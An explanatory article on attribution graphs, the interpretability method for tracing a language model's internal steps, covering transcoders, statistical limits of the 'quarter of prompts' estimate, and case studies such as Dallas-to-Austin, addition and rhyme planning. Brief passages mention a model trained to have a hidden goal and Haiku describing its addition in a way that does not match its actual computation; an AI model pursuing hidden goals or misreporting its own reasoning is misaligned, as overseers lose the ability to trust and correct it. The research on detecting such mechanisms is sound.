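# How much of a language model's behaviour attribution graphs explain

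## What an attribution graph shows and what it leaves out

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps inside a language model that led to one particular output token on one particular prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of information active inside the model, and its arrows represent the influence of one piece on another. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs and reports most of its measurements on an 18-layer research model called 18L. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the graphs to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic released code for drawing graphs of open models such as Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*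 (2025), says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's internal steps. How much they reveal depends on what each stage of construction keeps and discards.

Given the prompt *Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is*, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training text. The output is the same either way, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out which it did.

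### Tokens, layers and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and it produces new tokens one at a time. It turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part. Attention moves information between token positions through units called heads. Each head has a QK circuit, which sets how heavily the head draws on each position (the attention pattern), and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there. The MLP processes information within a single position using many simple units called neurons. Both parts add their results to a running total at each position, called the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. A normalisation step repeatedly rescales these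 numbers along the way. At the end, the model converts the total at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

Listing the neurons that were active rarely explains a model's answer, because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate in unrelated contexts. Researchers suspect that this is partly due to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

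The usual remedy is to train a second network with far more units than the original has neurons, and to penalise it for having many active at once. The resulting units, called features, are each active on few tokens and often match a concept a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the moment before the name of a state capital. The match is sometimes loose, and Lindsey and colleagues concede that the notion of a feature is still fuzzy and changes as the tools improve.

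### A readable stand-in for the MLP layers

Attribution graphs get their features from transcoders. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output using features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) adopted them to address a weakness in earlier methods. By altering features on one input, researchers could show that a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP layer helped activate another feature after it. They could not tell whether the Polish feature would have that effect on a different input, or whether a feature for English surnames would have done the same. A transcoder replaces the whole layer with units that people can interpret, so the path from one feature to the next no longer runs through neurons they can't interpret.

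Ameisen and colleagues use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder or CLT. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of the features at that layer are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is a table of learned weights, the encoder, and JumpReLU is a function that leaves a number unchanged above a threshold and sets it to zero below. The number that goes into the function is the feature's pre-activation. The transcoder then reconstructs the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

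$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The decoder weights $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ determine what a feature at layer $\ell'$ contributes to the output at layer $\ell$. Training minimises the squared distance between the reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true output $y^{\ell}$, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty rises with a feature's activation and then levels off, so it approximates a count of the active features. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million features for 18L, and with up to 30 million for Haiku. The Dallas graph was built with the 30-million-feature version.

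Features are allowed to write across layers because this shortens the graphs. On the prompt *Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:*, a graph built from per-layer transcoders, whose features each write to only one layer, contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features passing on the same information. In the cross-layer version, the whole path shrank to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another along the longer path, and they acknowledge that the shorter graph hides this interaction if it also happens in the original model.

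The replacement model uses the transcoder's reconstructions in place of every MLP output, while attention works as before. With the largest transcoder for 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts. Errors compound because an error at one layer alters the input to the next.

### From one prompt to a graph

To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore build a closer copy, the local replacement model, which is valid for that prompt alone. They run the original model on the prompt and record what happens. In the copy they hold the attention patterns at their recorded values, and likewise the numbers by which the normalisation steps divide. At every layer and token position they then add back whatever the transcoder got wrong:

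$$y^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell}$$

The term $e^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction error, and its size varies with the model and the number of features. Adding the error back makes the copy match the original exactly, in its internal activations as well as its output. On the Dallas prompt, for example, the copy gives "Austin" the same probability as Haiku does.

This match holds by construction, so it is no evidence that the copy and the original compute the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that fits a complicated curve at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. The match also doesn't show whether the two models would still agree after a change to their internal state, which the researchers call mechanistic faithfulness.

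Attention and normalisation depend on the input in complicated ways. Freezing them as constants makes the influence of one feature on another's pre-activation linear, so doubling the first feature's activation doubles its effect. Each arrow in the graph can then have a single well-defined number.

The graph has four kinds of node. Output nodes represent the most likely next tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. Feature nodes represent features active at a given token position. Embedding nodes represent the tokens of the prompt. Error nodes represent the reconstruction error at one layer and position. Nobody can label the error nodes, and they have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones because the method doesn't explain where the errors come from.

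For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the weight of the arrow is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$, along the residual stream and through the OV circuits of attention heads, that do not pass through another feature. The pre-activation $h_t$ of any feature is then the sum of its incoming arrows:

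$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

The sum includes all nodes, error nodes among them, at earlier layers and at the same or earlier token positions. On the Dallas prompt, it splits the pre-activation of a feature that promotes "Austin" into separate contributions from each Texas feature, each feature for capitals, and every other node in the sum.

Ameisen and colleagues examine how 18L completes an invented acronym, NDAG, for *The National Digital Analytics Group*. The strongest input to one feature that promotes continuations containing "DA" is a feature for the word "digital" (0.098), followed by one from the group for "Analytics" (0.083) and an error node from layer 12 (0.071). A feature for short acronyms contributes negatively (−0.020). Most of these inputs are easy to interpret, but the error node, one of the largest, has no interpretation.

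A complete graph is far too large to look at. Around a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Researchers therefore prune the graph, removing nodes and arrows whose combined direct and indirect influence on the output is small. At the default settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and, by the measure that Ameisen and colleagues use, reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

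### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The remaining work is manual. A researcher labels each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most and the tokens it promotes, then groups features that play the same role on the prompt into a supernode. In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues formed a "capital" supernode from four features that activate most strongly on the exact word "capital" and several broader ones. One of the broader features also activates in a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province, and another on phrases for "capital city" in several languages. On this prompt, all of these features seem to do the same job. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours for a prompt of only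 tens of words.

In the finished graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the "capital" features activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general, which Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the probability of the token "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. The answer thus combines genuine reasoning with something closer to memorised association. Lindsey and colleagues stress that even this picture simplifies the mechanism considerably.

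All of this describes the local replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about Haiku itself. Researchers test it by changing the activations of features in the original model and comparing the result with what the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. They then inhibited one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original value. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led to completions that were not capitals.

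In the best-known test, Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found the same structure, with California features where the Texas features had been. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because features for these places fit less naturally into a circuit that handles states.

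The swap and inhibition results together are good evidence that Haiku uses a Texas step and that its answer depends on it. They do not measure how much of the ordinary answer runs through Texas and how much through the shortcut. The experiments set feature activations to negative values, which pushes the model into states it would not reach in a normal run. They can therefore confirm that a path exists more easily than they can measure its share of the answer.

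### Where explanation can be lost

Even on a prompt that traces as well as this one, part of the computation can drop out at any of the following stages.

- The transcoder misses part of each MLP output, which enters the graph as error nodes that nobody can interpret.
- Frozen attention preserves what moved between tokens and omits why the heads moved it.
- Features that were inactive on the prompt get no node, even if the answer depended on their being off.
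- Pruning removes influences that are weak one by one and may be substantial together.
- The people who read the graph label features approximately, merge them, and choose which paths to draw.
- The transcoder may arrive at the right output through mechanisms that the original model does not share.

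## The estimate that graphs give insight on a quarter of prompts

Enough survives these losses for a researcher to understand the answer on some prompts, such as the Dallas prompt, but not on others. The main published estimate of how often graphs give this understanding comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who reported in March 2025 that attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They added that the share is difficult to quantify precisely.

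The estimate is hard to interpret because the researchers do not say how many prompts they tried or how they chose them. They also do not say who judged the graphs, whether a second person checked the judgements, or what made an insight satisfying.

The wording of "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests two different standards. The introduction describes successes as cases where the graphs taught something interesting, while the limitations section describes failures as cases where they did not lead to a satisfactory description of the mechanisms behind a behaviour. A prompt can meet one standard without meeting the other. For example, in about half of the poems studied, Haiku activated features for a rhyming word before starting the line that ends in that word. A graph that reveals this teaches its reader something interesting, even if most of the route to the answer remains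 unclear. Another graph might fully explain an answer without revealing anything surprising.

The choice of prompts could have raised or lowered the share. Researchers may favour prompts they expect a new tool to handle, or they may go after difficult behaviours such as hallucinations or jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Either way, the prompts that one team at Anthropic tried poorly represent what people usually type into Haiku.

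### Why the number of prompts matters

Suppose that the team had drawn its prompts at random and judged them all consistently. The share of successes would still differ from the true rate by chance, and the fewer the prompts, the larger the likely difference. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true rates are compatible with an observed share. For a share $\hat{p}$ among $n$ prompts, the interval is

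$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. If "a quarter" meant 5 prompts out of 20, the true rate could lie anywhere from about 11% to about 47%. If it meant 50 out of 200, the range would shrink to about 20% to 31%. With 20 prompts, then, the same estimate fits a tool that fails nearly nine times in ten and a tool that works almost half the time.

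The uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives, because the formula is for unrelated prompts. Researchers often try variants of a prompt that has already worked, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Oakland after Dallas, and variants tend to succeed or fail together. Twenty prompts made up of four sets of five variants therefore provide less information than twenty unrelated prompts.

### What a success covers

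Lindsey and colleagues call the successful cases they published "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools" and present them as existence proofs. Each case is evidence that Haiku uses a certain mechanism in a certain context, but doesn't show how common the mechanism is. They write that even in these cases their discoveries capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and they acknowledge that the simplifications in their diagrams were subjective.

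A researcher can be satisfied with understanding a small part of a graph because much of any graph is dull. On an addition prompt, many features represent only that the text is about numbers, and many others raise the probability of numbers in general. The model needs these features, but they don't explain how it picks the right number. The researchers call such parts "boring" circuits and concentrate on what they call the crux of the behaviour. An insight into the crux can be valuable even if most of the graph goes unexamined, so the estimate does not mean that researchers understand a quarter of what Haiku does.

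Each graph also covers only one prompt. In a 2025 review of the method on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare a graph to an execution trace, the record of a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it can't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. To learn that, researchers have to compare graphs from many related prompts, which they mostly do by hand.

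The low success rate matters most for safety. If researchers looked for a dangerous mechanism, such as a hidden goal, and found none, Lindsey and colleagues think that this would provide only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance that they had simply missed it. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has the problem, and let $d$ be the probability that the search would find it. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of a problem after a search that found nothing is

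$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}$$

With $\pi = 10\%$ and $d = 25\%$, the probability falls only to about 7.7%. With $d = 90\%$, it would fall to about 1.1%. Nobody has measured $d$ for attribution graphs, and the one-in-four estimate can't be used in its place, because a dangerous mechanism might be harder to trace than the mechanisms behind an average prompt, particularly if it is spread over many weak features. It could also be easier to find if it is active on many prompts. For example, in a model that Anthropic trained to have a hidden goal, features related to the goal were active in every conversation with a user.

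### Discoveries or a success rate

Lindsey and colleagues don't consider the missing detail a serious problem, because they don't think a success rate is the best way to judge the method. They compare the method to a microscope, whose usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible, and argue that qualitative case studies are the best test of a tool in a field where researchers are still looking for the right concepts.

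Attribution graphs could be well worth using even if they fail on three prompts out of four. Without a graph, a researcher has to guess how a model produces an answer and then design an experiment to test the guess. The total effort is roughly the number of guesses multiplied by the effort of testing each one, and the right guess may be hard to think of. A graph suggests mechanisms to test. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours, although follow-up experiments can take longer. Researchers test each proposed mechanism in the original model, so failures on some prompts don't undermine successes on others.

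The argument is reasonable, but it rests partly on impressions. Lindsey and colleagues believe their graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call this a subjective judgement because they did not register their hypotheses in advance or run a blinded comparison. The time estimates apply to prompts on which the method worked. The average time per discovery also depends considerably on how long the team spent on a typical failure before giving up.

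Discoveries are also a poor basis for comparing tools, because they depend on the model and on the people using the tool. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that several groups have reproduced many of the original findings on small open models, where the behaviours and mechanisms were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. This could be because small models do less interesting things, which would not count against the graphs, or because the available transcoders are worse. We can't tell which from a list of discoveries, but we could by comparing success rates on the same prompts, with the same model and different transcoders.

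The strongest reason to measure how often graphs give insight is that many potential users can't choose their prompts. Someone investigating why a model gave a harmful answer has to explain that answer, and a successful graph of another prompt is little help. The relevant number for them is the success rate on prompts drawn at random from the cases they care about.

Measuring such a rate would be laborious. At one to two hours per graph, 200 prompts would take one reader 200 to 400 hours, and a second reader would double that. The result would also depend heavily on where the prompts came from. In ordinary text, many next tokens are words such as "the" or "of", and a graph that explains one of them may be correct but uninteresting. To report a meaningful rate, researchers would therefore have to decide which prompts count and state that choice clearly. The same applies to the one-in-four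 estimate, for which the choice is unknown.

### Later counts

As of October 2026, no later count of the share of prompts understood is known from Anthropic, the groups behind Neuronpedia or academic teams. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues mention that people had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, but this does not show how many of them anyone understood. They also write that "in many cases" there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

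The closest thing to a later count is a screening experiment by Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They automated the slowest manual step by having OpenAI's GPT-5 mini describe each feature in a graph and then sort the features into supernodes, which cost about five cents per heavily pruned graph. They ran this procedure on 1,000 Wikipedia prompts, using Google's Gemma-2-2B, and had another language model rate how interesting each graph was. The researchers reviewed ten graphs by hand and found two interesting.

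In one of the two, the prompt was *Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North*, and Gemma continued with "Fork". Many river features were active, although the prompt does not mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They take this as a sign that the model was planning ahead. In the other, about an Academy Award for a short film, the graph contained separate supernodes for several award categories that the model might have named next.

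The review doesn't establish how often graphs give insight across the 1,000 prompts. Two of the ten reviewed graphs gave insight, but those ten were the ones left after the automatic rating, and nobody reviewed the other 990. The rating also penalised graphs that explain an unremarkable answer well, because a graph scored low on one of the five criteria if its supernodes were the ones a knowledgeable person would have expected.

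The 1,000 prompts were not a random sample of Wikipedia either. Patel and colleagues kept only positions where Gemma's first choice was the word that came next, which excluded all the model's mistakes, and where that word had a probability of at most 80%. They also dropped positions where the next word was a function word such as "the". Only a few percent of candidates passed.

Patel and colleagues wrote 100 variations of the Dallas prompt, half about US states and half about countries, and the same procedure found a supernode for the intermediate state or country on 97 of them. Researchers already knew that this kind of prompt traces well, and success required only one supernode with the right label. The 97% success rate therefore measures something much narrower than satisfying insight, and it applies to a single sentence template.

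Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, came closer to the study design needed to measure a rate, though with another kind of graph. Each node represents the model's entire internal state at one layer and token, rather than a feature. The arrows come from passing a relevance score back through the network from the output. The team collected wrong answers that small Qwen3 models gave on four standard tests, which covered following instructions, acting as an agent, mathematics and coding. For each answer, they identified the first wrong token and a better alternative, and investigated why the model had preferred the wrong one.

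They then sorted the cases by whether a heat map of the input tokens was enough to explain the mistake, only the graph explained it, or neither did. On three of the four tests, the heat map alone was enough in most cases. In mathematics, a substantial fraction of mistakes remained unexplained even with the graph.

Depending on the test, only 17% to 41% of the wrong answers in this study were usable, mainly because there was often no alternative token that would have put the model back on track. On the instruction-following test, 20.8% of 265 wrong answers were usable, so even a perfect method could have explained only about a fifth of the original failures. Any future success rate calculated only on the usable answers would look far better than one calculated on all the failures.

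The two judges also often disagreed when they independently sorted the cases into the three categories. At first, they agreed on 71% of the instruction-following cases, 50% of the mathematics cases and 47% of the coding cases. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 88% of 34 coding cases. The samples were small, but people can apparently look at the same graph and disagree about whether it explains anything. "Satisfying insight" is vaguer than any of the three categories, so a second reader at Anthropic might have arrived at a different share.

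### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

Lindsey and colleagues refer readers to *Circuit Tracing* for a systematic evaluation of the method. The measurements by Ameisen and colleagues are more precise than the one-in-four estimate, but they are of different quantities, so it is better not to treat all these figures as versions of a single number, the percentage of the model that the method explains.

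| Quantity | What researchers measure | Where they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts understood | The share of prompts on which a reader arrives at a satisfactory explanation | In the reader's judgement of a graph |
| Tokens reproduced | How often the replacement model and the original model have the same most likely next token | In the replacement model, with errors left in |
| Activation reconstructed | How much of the MLP outputs the transcoder reproduces | At each MLP layer |
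| Influence carried by features | How much of the influence in a graph comes through features and not from error nodes | In the local replacement model, on one prompt |
| Intervention effects predicted | How closely the effects of changing a feature match what the graph implies | In the original model, after the change |

The quantities have different units and often come from different models. For example, the one-in-four estimate is for Haiku, while the finding that the replacement model reproduces about half of the tokens is for 18L. Even on the same model and prompts, one could not calculate any of them from the others.

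A transcoder's reconstruction error is a squared distance, which counts a mistake equally whether or not the output depends on it. A transcoder may miss a small part of an MLP output that decides the answer, or a large part that makes no difference on this prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found an example when they compared transcoders on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model from OpenAI. They tested "skip" transcoders, which add a direct linear connection from an MLP layer's input to its output. With the same number of active features, skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than ordinary per-layer transcoders, but generally no better replacement scores, which measure how much of a graph's influence on the output runs from the input tokens through features. The researchers suspect that the extra connections pass on errors from earlier layers.

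Better outputs don't guarantee a better graph either. The same group trained transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) fell, but to the researchers' surprise, the replacement score did not improve. Predictions can improve without the score improving, partly because the predictions come from the replacement model, where errors compound, while the score comes from the local replacement model, which corrects for them. Counting matching tokens is also a crude test of the outputs, since a tiny error can change the prediction when two tokens are nearly tied, while a large one may not change an easy prediction.

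A graph can also be confusing even when most of its influence passes through features. The features may be hard to label, or the answer may depend on the frozen attention patterns. Other graphs show the main step behind an answer through a few readable features, even though error nodes supply much of the remaining influence.

A readable graph may sometimes suggest the wrong kind of explanation. Earlier research found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that attribution graphs for addition do not seem to recover this structure, and instead contain features that resemble entries in a lookup table, each for certain combinations of inputs. They attribute this to transcoder training, which rewards preserving information but not geometry. A transcoder may therefore match the model's output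 on every prompt and still misrepresent how the model organises numbers in general.

Interventions test whether a part of the graph affects the original model, and an answer can depend on many parts. When Patel and colleagues doubled the activation of the supernode for the intermediate state or country, the correct capital became more likely, and when they set it to zero, the correct capital became less likely. This happened both on prompts that Gemma had answered correctly and on prompts it had answered incorrectly. On the prompts it got wrong, the experiment confirms that the intermediate step influences the answer but does not explain the error.

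## Behaviours that trace cleanly

For some behaviours, researchers have used a graph to identify a mechanism, predicted what would happen if they changed the features involved, and confirmed the prediction by experiment. The best-documented cases come from two papers Anthropic published in March 2025. In most of these cases, the graph still leaves out a step of the mechanism.

### Completing an acronym

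One of these cases is the invented acronym NDAG, which Ameisen and colleagues traced in 18L. After *The National Digital Analytics Group (N*, the model continues with "DAG", a single token in its vocabulary.

The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in a different case or context. On this prompt, they matter only because the word starts with D. Attention heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it activates features that promote a D in the right position in the acronym. The paths for A and G work the same way. All three paths then combine in features that promote continuations containing "DA" and in features that promote "DAG" itself. Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym and that the N is already there.

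To test this account, the researchers reversed the sign of every activation in one supernode at a time. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. The "DA" supernode weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", which matches the graph.

"National" has almost no influence on the output in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph doesn't explain. Their interventions could not test this because they held the attention patterns at the values from the normal run. The role of one of the four words in the name is therefore not established, even on the prompt that the paper uses to introduce the method.

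The same team traced how 18L completes *Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of* with "basketball", which it gives 65% probability. One path starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the probability of sports in general. The other starts at the name, raises the probability of "basketball" and lowers that of "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either path had a large effect on the answer and a much smaller one on the other path, so the two seem to run in parallel. How the model gathers information about Jordan is less clear. The researchers grouped a complicated set of features into one supernode for him, including a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

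### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is the most thoroughly checked case. Given *calc: 36+59=*, Haiku answers "95". In its graph, one set of paths estimates the size of the sum and another works out its last digit. In the first set, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

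Ameisen and colleagues call the feature for the combination of 6 and 9 a lookup table feature, because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Some intermediate step of this kind is necessary. Before such a step, a feature can only add up separate contributions from the two numbers, so its pre-activation has the form $h(x,y) = f(x) + g(y)$, plus a constant. It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

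A model can't go from two separate numbers to a general "sum is 5" feature in one step. In one step, the feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the feature were active whenever the sum is 5, its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 would both be above the activation threshold. At least one of its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4 would then be above the threshold too, so the feature would also be active for a sum other than 5.

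Interventions on Haiku mostly matched the graph. Suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. But suppressing the features for the 9 produced 91, whereas 6+6 would suggest 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into coincidences like the 98. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path.

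The researchers also ran all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99. For each feature, they recorded the activation at the equals sign and plotted it on a grid with one number along each side. A diagonal stripe means the feature depends on the sum, and a regular pattern of dots means it depends on the last digits. For these prompts, the grid describes the feature completely, which is almost never possible for features about ordinary language. The grids also showed labelling mistakes. For example, the researchers had relied on text examples alone when they labelled a feature for 6 plus 9 as a general feature for sums ending in 5.

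They then looked at the prompt-independent connections between features. Across the whole model, these connections are hard to read because many features that are never active together have large connections that make no difference in practice. When the team kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts, most connections made sense. This check goes well beyond a single graph, but it covers only direct connections along the residual stream and describes the transcoder's version of Haiku.

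Lindsey and colleagues found the same 6-plus-9 feature active in text with no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active just before the end time of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, Haiku predicted 1998. They do not know how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it picks the numbers to add.

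When asked how it had reached 95, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph for 95 contained the same parallel paths as before, which Haiku's account did not mention.

### Opposites in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the three graphs share most of their structure. Features for the idea of an opposite combine with features for smallness to activate features for largeness. In parallel, features that track the language, such as those that respond to an opening quotation mark in a French text, make the model more likely to output a word in that language. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to survive pruning in all three graphs. Comparing only the pruned graphs would therefore underestimate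 how much processing the languages share.

The researchers tested the three ingredients separately:

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt, and Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
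- They replaced the early features that track the language, and Haiku gave the same answer in another language.

The synonym swap needed six times the features' activation on the prompt they came from, and it started to work at about four times. This is far outside the model's normal range, but the swap took effect at a similar point in all three languages.

The graphs leave out the important link from "opposite" to "large". Lindsey and colleagues think that the features for opposites change where attention heads attend, and they describe the case as a kind of counterexample to their own method. The swaps show that these features affect the answer, but not how the model uses them to turn "small" into "large".

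To see whether the sharing went beyond these prompts, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers overlapped considerably more. The overlap was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model. This supports the idea that languages share concepts in general, but it doesn't establish that the same circuits connect those concepts.

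### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to write poems by choosing each rhyming word only when it reached the end of a line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a couplet. Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph for "rabbit" suggests that Haiku planned the rhyme rather than improvising it. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, before Haiku had written any of the second line. In a separate graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which suggests that the planned word also shaped the words leading up to it.

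The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated "green", a planning feature from another poem, one token at a time. This changed the line's last word only at the newline. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the chosen word in 70% of cases. In the printed examples, the new lines often fail to rhyme with the first, and one line for which they activated "rabbit" ends in "hare".

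Lindsey and colleagues give two possible explanations for finding planned words in only about half of the poems: the transcoder may have no features for some planned words, or Haiku may not always plan. Missing features would mean the graphs missed a real mechanism in up to half of the poems, whereas if Haiku wasn't planning, there was no such mechanism to find. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes, so the proportion of poems with planned words can't be read as the method's success rate.

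The 70% result shows that Haiku will usually write towards a planned word if someone activates one, but not that it chooses one by itself, so it doesn't settle the question. Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking, without a transcoder, for planned words in the poems where they found no features.

### Planning in open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, which have 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (learned numbers). Ameisen helped develop the method as a lead on *Circuit Tracing*, so the study extends that work and is not an independent replication. They used per-layer transcoders with about 164,000 features in each layer.

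They set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word (forward planning), and the representation must also cause it to write a context that fits the word (backward planning). Being able to predict a later word from the model's internal state isn't enough, because that information may not affect what the model does. For example, the later tokens of a model that always repeats the same word are predictable, but the model isn't planning.

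Three of the tasks test whether a model chooses a small word to suit the word after it. Given *Someone who handles financial records is*, the model should output "an", because "accountant" comes next. The fourth task is to complete 985 rhyming couplets.

| Task | What the model has to anticipate | Where Hanna and Ameisen found a mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | The noun, such as "accountant" | Clear at 14B, partial at 4B and 8B. The two smallest models always chose "a" |
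| "is" or "are" | The number left after a subtraction | Clear at 8B and 14B. The 4B model chose "is" correctly slightly less often than chance, and smaller models failed |
| Spanish "el" or "la" | The noun, such as "pulpo" (octopus) | None that interventions could confirm at any size |
| Rhyming couplets | The rhyme, and a line that leads up to it | The rhyming sound at 8B and 14B. No strong evidence at any size that the line was written to suit it |

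On the "an" prompts, the graph for the 14B model runs from features for "accountant" to features that promote "an", and from there to the output. When Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero on prompts the models had answered correctly, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five on prompts the models had got wrong, the probability rose sharply, including in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. These changes made little difference on prompts where the answer was "a", probably because "a" is the more common article and the models choose it anyway.

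The "accountant" features seem to promote "an" at least partly through the features in between, rather than only directly. Repeating the experiment with all other features frozen made the effect much weaker.

The small models could do the arithmetic but did not use the answer in time to choose correctly between "is" and "are". Given the wrong verb, they still produced the correct number and wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

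The Spanish task is informative because its prompts have almost the same form as the "a" and "an" prompts. At best, models recognised fewer than 60% of the cases that called for "la". Interventions had little effect because few planning features were active. These responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 may be weak in languages other than English and Chinese.

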